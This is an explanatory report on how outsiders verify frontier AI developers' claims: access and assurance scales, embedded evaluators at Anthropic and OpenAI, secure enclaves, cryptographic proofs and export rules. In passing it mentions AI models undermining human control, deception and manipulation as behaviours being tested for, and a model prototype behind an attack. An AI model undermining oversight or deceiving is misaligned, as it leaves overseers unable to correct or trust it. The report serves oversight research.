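The technical layers also bring back the problem of trusting a sealed instrument with a green lamp. A Chinese inspector has little reason to trust a security feature that an American company designed into a chip, and an American developer would worry that a network tap was copying its model. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to examine the devices before anyone installs them. They also warn that the system could leak secrets or concentrate power, particularly if the same hardware could switch off a country's chips. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown.

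### Where AI differs from weapons

A careful count will show whether plutonium is missing from a store, but it won't reveal a stolen or undeclared copy of a model, because copying leaves the original unchanged. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive in a coat pocket. The chemical weapons inspectors who watch vehicles at the gate but can't search people would miss it.

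AI training also leaves much less physical evidence than nuclear work does. IAEA inspectors could find uranium particles in Iran long after the activity that produced them. A chip that has finished a forbidden training run and had its memory wiped may look the same as one that never took part. Inspectors who arrive afterward would depend on power records, network logs and what people remember, so the monitoring has to be in place before the work starts. For the same reason, a challenge inspection with up to five days between warning and entry would work poorly for investigating an AI developer unless someone had already secured the records.

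In other respects AI is easier to check. Training a frontier model takes a lot of electricity and many specialized chips, which come from few manufacturers. That makes the largest projects more like a uranium enrichment plant than the thousands of ordinary laboratories that worried Mahley. Inspectors can also repeat a computation if they control the small random differences between runs, whereas they can't rerun the manufacture of a warhead. And they can confirm that two model files are identical by comparing digital fingerprints, without the neutron tests proposed for comparing warheads.

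The advantage of size disappears once training is over. Running a finished model, or retraining it to remove its safeguards, can take a small fraction of the computing used to train it, and Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude such smaller projects. Their methods would suit checking claims about how a developer trained a large model, or whether the model it tested is the one it deployed at scale. They would be little help in finding a copy that someone had already taken.

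## Structured access to frontier models

An AI developer can let outsiders use a model without giving them a copy. The model stays on the developer's computers, and the developer controls what each outsider can do with it. Researchers call this structured access.

Structured access began as a way to limit misuse. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it. The next year, it offered GPT-3 only through an online interface, where it could monitor what customers did. In 2022, the researcher Toby Shevlane recommended such arrangements for dangerous AI systems in general. Shevlane wanted developers to restrict how people use a model and to prevent users from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it.

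Those restrictions also hinder safety evaluators, who may need to retrain a model to bring out a hidden ability. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager proposed interfaces that would let outside researchers do more of this work. Charnock and colleagues now use "structured access" for interfaces that give evaluators deeper access while still protecting the model. The developer still keeps the weights, but the purpose of structured access has widened from preventing dangerous uses by the public to also letting a few outsiders look for such uses.

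### Two scales from January 2026

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues published a scale for grading the access an outside evaluator gets, and Brundage and colleagues published one for grading how much confidence an outside audit justifies.

| Access level | What the evaluator gets | Matching phrase in the EU code | When it might suit | What it allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | Basic assurance; finding some weaknesses |
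| AL2 | Limited access to the model's internals and substantial information | "The state of the art" | A release with much greater abilities | More targeted tests that bring out more of the model's ability |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | "More innovative" | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result | Probably the most accurate estimate of the risk |

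Testing at AL1 can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it gives only weak evidence that a model lacks one. A model's failure on a test is more informative at AL3, because the evaluator can retrain the model and examine its internals before concluding that the ability is missing.

The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access, which may mean the access described by any of the three phrases in the table. The match between levels and phrases is Charnock and colleagues' own, so it has no legal force. Even if it is right, a developer that gives only AL1 access can argue that it has followed the code. The length of access also matters, since an evaluator with the weights for three days may learn less than one who can prompt the model for a month. Some evaluators get no access before release.

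Brundage and colleagues call their grades AI Assurance Levels.

| Assurance level | What the auditors do | What they can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Audit a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | The system has certain properties, if the company's information is right |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole | Whether the company's practices, as well as one system, support its claims |
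| AAL-3 | Take fewer statements for granted and cover the full range of systems, processes and risks | The same, with fewer assumptions |
| AAL-4 | Check continuously, with methods that work even if the company tries to deceive them | The company has not deceived them about anything important |

In January, AAL-1 was the highest level that anyone had achieved. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

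Good access doesn't guarantee high assurance. An evaluator could run any analysis on a set of weights and still reach only AAL-1 if it had to take the developer's word that customers use those same weights.

### Security risks from evaluators

Deeper access also gives thieves more to steal. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, held three workshops on the problem in late 2025, and its report draws on 39 experts. In the report, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, name seven risks:

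- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- tampering with the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen passwords or keys
- access that continues after it should have ended

The report rates how severe each risk is for six types of access, from sending prompts to entering the computing infrastructure. It lists technical, procedural and contractual precautions and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. That division is useful because the security of an evaluation depends on both organizations.

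METR had two security incidents in 2026 and calls both near-misses (METR, 2026). It reports that the second included a failed attempt to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by accident. In RUSI's terms, the first incident was a stolen key and the second an accidental exposure. METR could have prevented either without any change in what developers let it see.

The ratings rest on expert judgment, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project, and developers' staff took part alongside evaluators. The report covers only closed models and private evaluators, so it gives no ratings for government inspectors. It is more useful for deciding how to protect a given kind of access than how much access the public interest requires.

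### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a strong argument for the change. Evaluators had usually tested a model's final version shortly before release, but the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't see by testing the model.

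Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had started work. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic says it can't publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive.

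OpenAI announced its program on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, had already set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Risk assessments; the first covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behavior |
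| Access | "Employee-like" | A few models, including at least one internal one; their raw reasoning; selected tests and many transcripts |
| Length | Ongoing; the first assessment took eleven weeks | Six weeks from early December |
| Veto | None | None over the report, but Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information; METR may disclose this and say whether it mattered | OpenAI may request cuts to non-public information; Transluce may say whether they mattered |
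| Delay | METR published a week after the first assessment ended | OpenAI sees the report before release |
| Payment | None; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |

The ban on publishing about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table. If Transluce found another model like the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it could not tell the public. It could tell only OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gets the full findings. Transluce can at least report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and it says its access is not "employee-level."

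Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team is testing four claims: that training didn't reward models for undermining human control, that strong tests don't bring out such behavior, that models haven't tried it while in use inside OpenAI, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable.

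*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another of Apollo's terms, which bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a month, Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs or persuade OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of rumors, but it also gives the company influence over the evidence outsiders most need to check claims about its practices. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

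METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful work. METR chooses what to investigate within that run. Goodfire will study the internal activity of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work, and it looks more like technical help than independent verification, although Goodfire also plans to publish findings.

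OpenAI's protocols let it request a delay before publication. Transluce's six weeks were only beginning in early December, so it is too soon to judge how OpenAI will use its rights. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers already thought the access fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agreed but praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators.

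### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR published the first results of its embedded work on November 5, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time from August 12 to October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

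METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup.

The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

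Readers can examine this part of the argument, but not most of the rest. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still state its main conclusions and list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. This is better than silence, but readers can't test the conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that many people nevertheless changed their forecasts after reading them.

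The redactions are harder to accept because METR said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. An economist or a benchmark specialist might have suggested another. Cotra (2026) made the general objection in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. The science of losing control of AI is so young, Cotra argues, that auditors have few standard claims or methods to verify, and researchers can't develop good standards if they have to rely on judgments whose basis they can't see.

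Confidential access exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one indicator.

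Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but it left out how close and uncertain the answer was. Prompting the models would not have revealed this. A second METR paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

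### Hiding the model and the test from each other

Embedded evaluators protect a developer's secrets by promising not to reveal them. A technical approach would provide mutual privacy by hiding those secrets from the evaluators and the evaluators' test from the developer. Evaluators want their test hidden so that the developer can't train on the questions.

A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip, can provide mutual privacy by running an agreed program on secret inputs and releasing only the agreed output. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner can't normally read it.

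Suppose an evaluator has 300 unpublished math problems, and a developer claims that "this test set was not in the training data." Neither wants to show its material to the other. They could check the claim as follows:

1. The developer computes a digital fingerprint of its training data, mixed with a secret random number, and publishes it. This is a commitment. If the developer later changes even one letter of the data, the fingerprint will no longer match.
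2. Both sides read and approve a program. It outputs 1 if any run of 13 words appears in both a test problem and the training data, and 0 if none does.
3. The developer loads the program into the enclave. The chip computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. Both sides check this signed statement, called an attestation, before they send anything secret.
4. The developer and the evaluator encrypt their material so that only this enclave can read it. The program recomputes the fingerprint of the training data and stops if it doesn't match the commitment.
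5. The program compares the two sets, releases a signed 1 or 0, and deletes its copies.

The amount of data isn't a serious obstacle. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take up roughly 60 terabytes as text. An enclave that read one gigabyte a second would need about 17 hours to read it all.

The output is a single bit because a longer answer could reveal secrets. If the program printed every matching passage, the evaluator could use it to copy parts of the training data. Even with one-bit answers, 20 well-chosen questions can distinguish among about a million possibilities, so the two sides should also limit the number of runs. The commitment protects the evaluator's test problems, because a developer that could change its data between runs could insert guesses at the problems and see which ones matched.

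A 0 doesn't prove that the developer never trained on the problems. The developer could have used a translation or a paraphrase, which wouldn't share 13 words in a row with the original. A 1 might come from a standard phrase that appears in thousands of textbooks. The evaluator would want to try the program on known examples of both cases before relying on its answer.

### What an enclave can't check for itself

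The evaluator and the developer still have to trust the chip. In October 2025, American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory, extracted secret keys and forged attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has if it hosts the enclave in its own data center. An evaluator would therefore be safer with a machine in a building that neither side controls.

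The evaluator also has to trust that the developer trained the model on exactly the data it committed to, which is a much bigger problem. The enclave can show that nobody changed the files after the commitment, but it can't detect a file that the developer left out. A dishonest developer could commit to a clean copy of the data and train on a different one.

This would be harder if the developer published commitments during training, before it knew which test an evaluator would ask about. The evaluator could also compare the amount of committed data with the training logs, or repeat randomly chosen parts of the training, as in some proposals for AI arms control. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed checking saved versions of a model for signs that it had recently been trained on particular data.

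A test set is so small that most of these checks would miss it. If each of the 300 problems is 200 tokens long, the set is 60,000 tokens, while a large model may process several million in a single training step. A model usually has to be trained on a text several times to memorize it, so cheating would affect more than one step. But an inspector who repeated a few randomly chosen steps would probably still miss it. These methods are much better at showing that a developer trained a model on a large dataset than at proving that the developer left out a small one.

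Enclaves have worked on small examples. In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried a mutually private evaluation with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using GPT-2 and public biology questions as stand-ins for a secret model and a secret test. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in the same year that running language models in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips slowed most queries by less than 7%. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think enclaves must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate. For example, everyone involved still has to be online at once.

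The main evaluation pilots of 2026 relied on people and contracts. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes METR's examination of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16. Like the eleven weeks at Anthropic and Apollo's four months at OpenAI, that work required judgment about questions nobody could have programmed in advance. An enclave can compare two sets of text, but it can't detect that a public report omits something important.

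### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof, which uses the same principle as the marble game for checking warheads, could remove the need to trust a chip maker. A developer would commit to its model's weights, run the model, and produce a mathematical proof that the output came from those weights. Anyone could check the proof without learning the weights.

Proofs of training would also help with false data. In 2024, Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated a system in which a developer commits to its data and its model, then proves that training on those data produced that model. A developer that had trained the model on something else couldn't pass this check with a clean copy of the data. But the system worked on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, and the developer had to reveal the model's architecture, which frontier developers often keep secret.

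The computation needed for larger proofs is still a major obstacle. Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, while the pass itself takes about a second or less. Training is much harder to prove. In the same year, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years, and a frontier model may be 100,000 times larger. Charnock and colleagues think that zero-knowledge proofs, like enclaves, will probably have to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

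Developers could use proofs sooner for narrower claims. For example, a developer could prove that a random sample of answers from its public product came from the same weights an evaluator had tested. That would address one of the hardest parts of checking a system card, which is confirming that the released model is the one tested. At 15 minutes each, 50 such proofs would take about half a day, although a proof for a frontier model would take longer than one for Sun's much smaller model.

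### Which secrecy laws still apply

These arrangements were designed mainly with trade secrets in mind, and they do less about export controls and classification.

| Arrangement | Trade secrets | Export controls | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interface with extra tools | The weights stay with the developer, though some outputs may reveal details of the model | Not an export on the Commerce Department's traditional reading, unless an answer contains controlled technology | No help if the test or the result is classified |
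| Embedded evaluators | Contracts and redactions protect them | Showing unpublished training methods to a foreign evaluator can be an export | Evaluators need clearances for any classified work |
| Secure enclave | Neither side sees the other's material | Depends partly on where the enclave is | The enclave needs government approval, and the result may still be classified |

Suppose the British institute wants to test an American model in an enclave in London. Under US export rules, sending encrypted software abroad isn't an export if it stays encrypted all the way to the intended recipient and meets certain other conditions. But the London enclave has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the developer couldn't safely assume the exception applies. The developer would do better to keep the enclave in California and have the institute send its encrypted test there. The institute would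 then receive only a score, which contains no controlled technology.

Even an enclave might not be enough if the government imposed another order like the one in June 2026, which in effect treated ordinary use through an interface as an export. An enclave hides the weights but still lets a foreign evaluator use the model. Such an order could also affect embedded evaluators. If one of METR's six staff at Anthropic were a foreign national, that person could lose access to the model overnight, whatever Anthropic had promised METR.

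The chip's encryption wouldn't be enough to let a government agency put classified nuclear questions into a commercial enclave. The agency would need a computer and a building approved for that material. An enclave also depends on both sides reading the program before they run it. If the grading rules are classified, the developer's engineers can't read them without clearances, so the developer has to trust the agency about what the program does with the model's weights. The agency could also classify the output, even a single bit.

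An enclave can solve part of this problem when only the test is secret. The agency could write a simple, unclassified program that compares a model's answers with an encrypted answer key. Cleared staff would run it in an approved building, and the developer could inspect everything except the questions and the key. An official would still decide whether to publish the score.

### What happens if a company ends the access

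Companies give METR, Apollo and Transluce access voluntarily and can withdraw it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and because METR has too few people and too many personal ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at those companies and that it shares a research center with some of their employees.

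Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison works for day-to-day access, but a bank can't remove its supervisor or decide which parts of a report the public may read. An AI company can do both, so an evaluator who hopes to return has a reason to be tactful. METR and Transluce refuse payment, which removes one reason to please the company, but the company still controls the access they need most.

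A company can easily narrow a voluntary promise of access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised employee-level access in September, but nobody outside the company could make it keep that promise, and by November it had offered Transluce six weeks with a few models.

METR's work at Anthropic is evidence against the strongest version of the objection. METR told the public that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence, and it questioned how the company had described its own speedup. An evaluator afraid of losing access would have had good reason to leave out both. The public would also notice if METR's staff suddenly left, because Anthropic announced their arrival. A company would be more likely to stay within the agreement but make the access less useful, for example by answering questions slowly or narrowing the next assignment.

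Evaluators can make such changes easier to see. Transluce's promise to publish its refused requests is a good start. Contracts could also set a minimum term, require a public explanation if either side ends the work early, and let the evaluator publish its completed findings after it leaves. These terms would discourage the company from withdrawing, but only a law could prevent it from doing so. Until then, the public can learn a lot about a company from embedded evaluators only while the company is willing to be checked.
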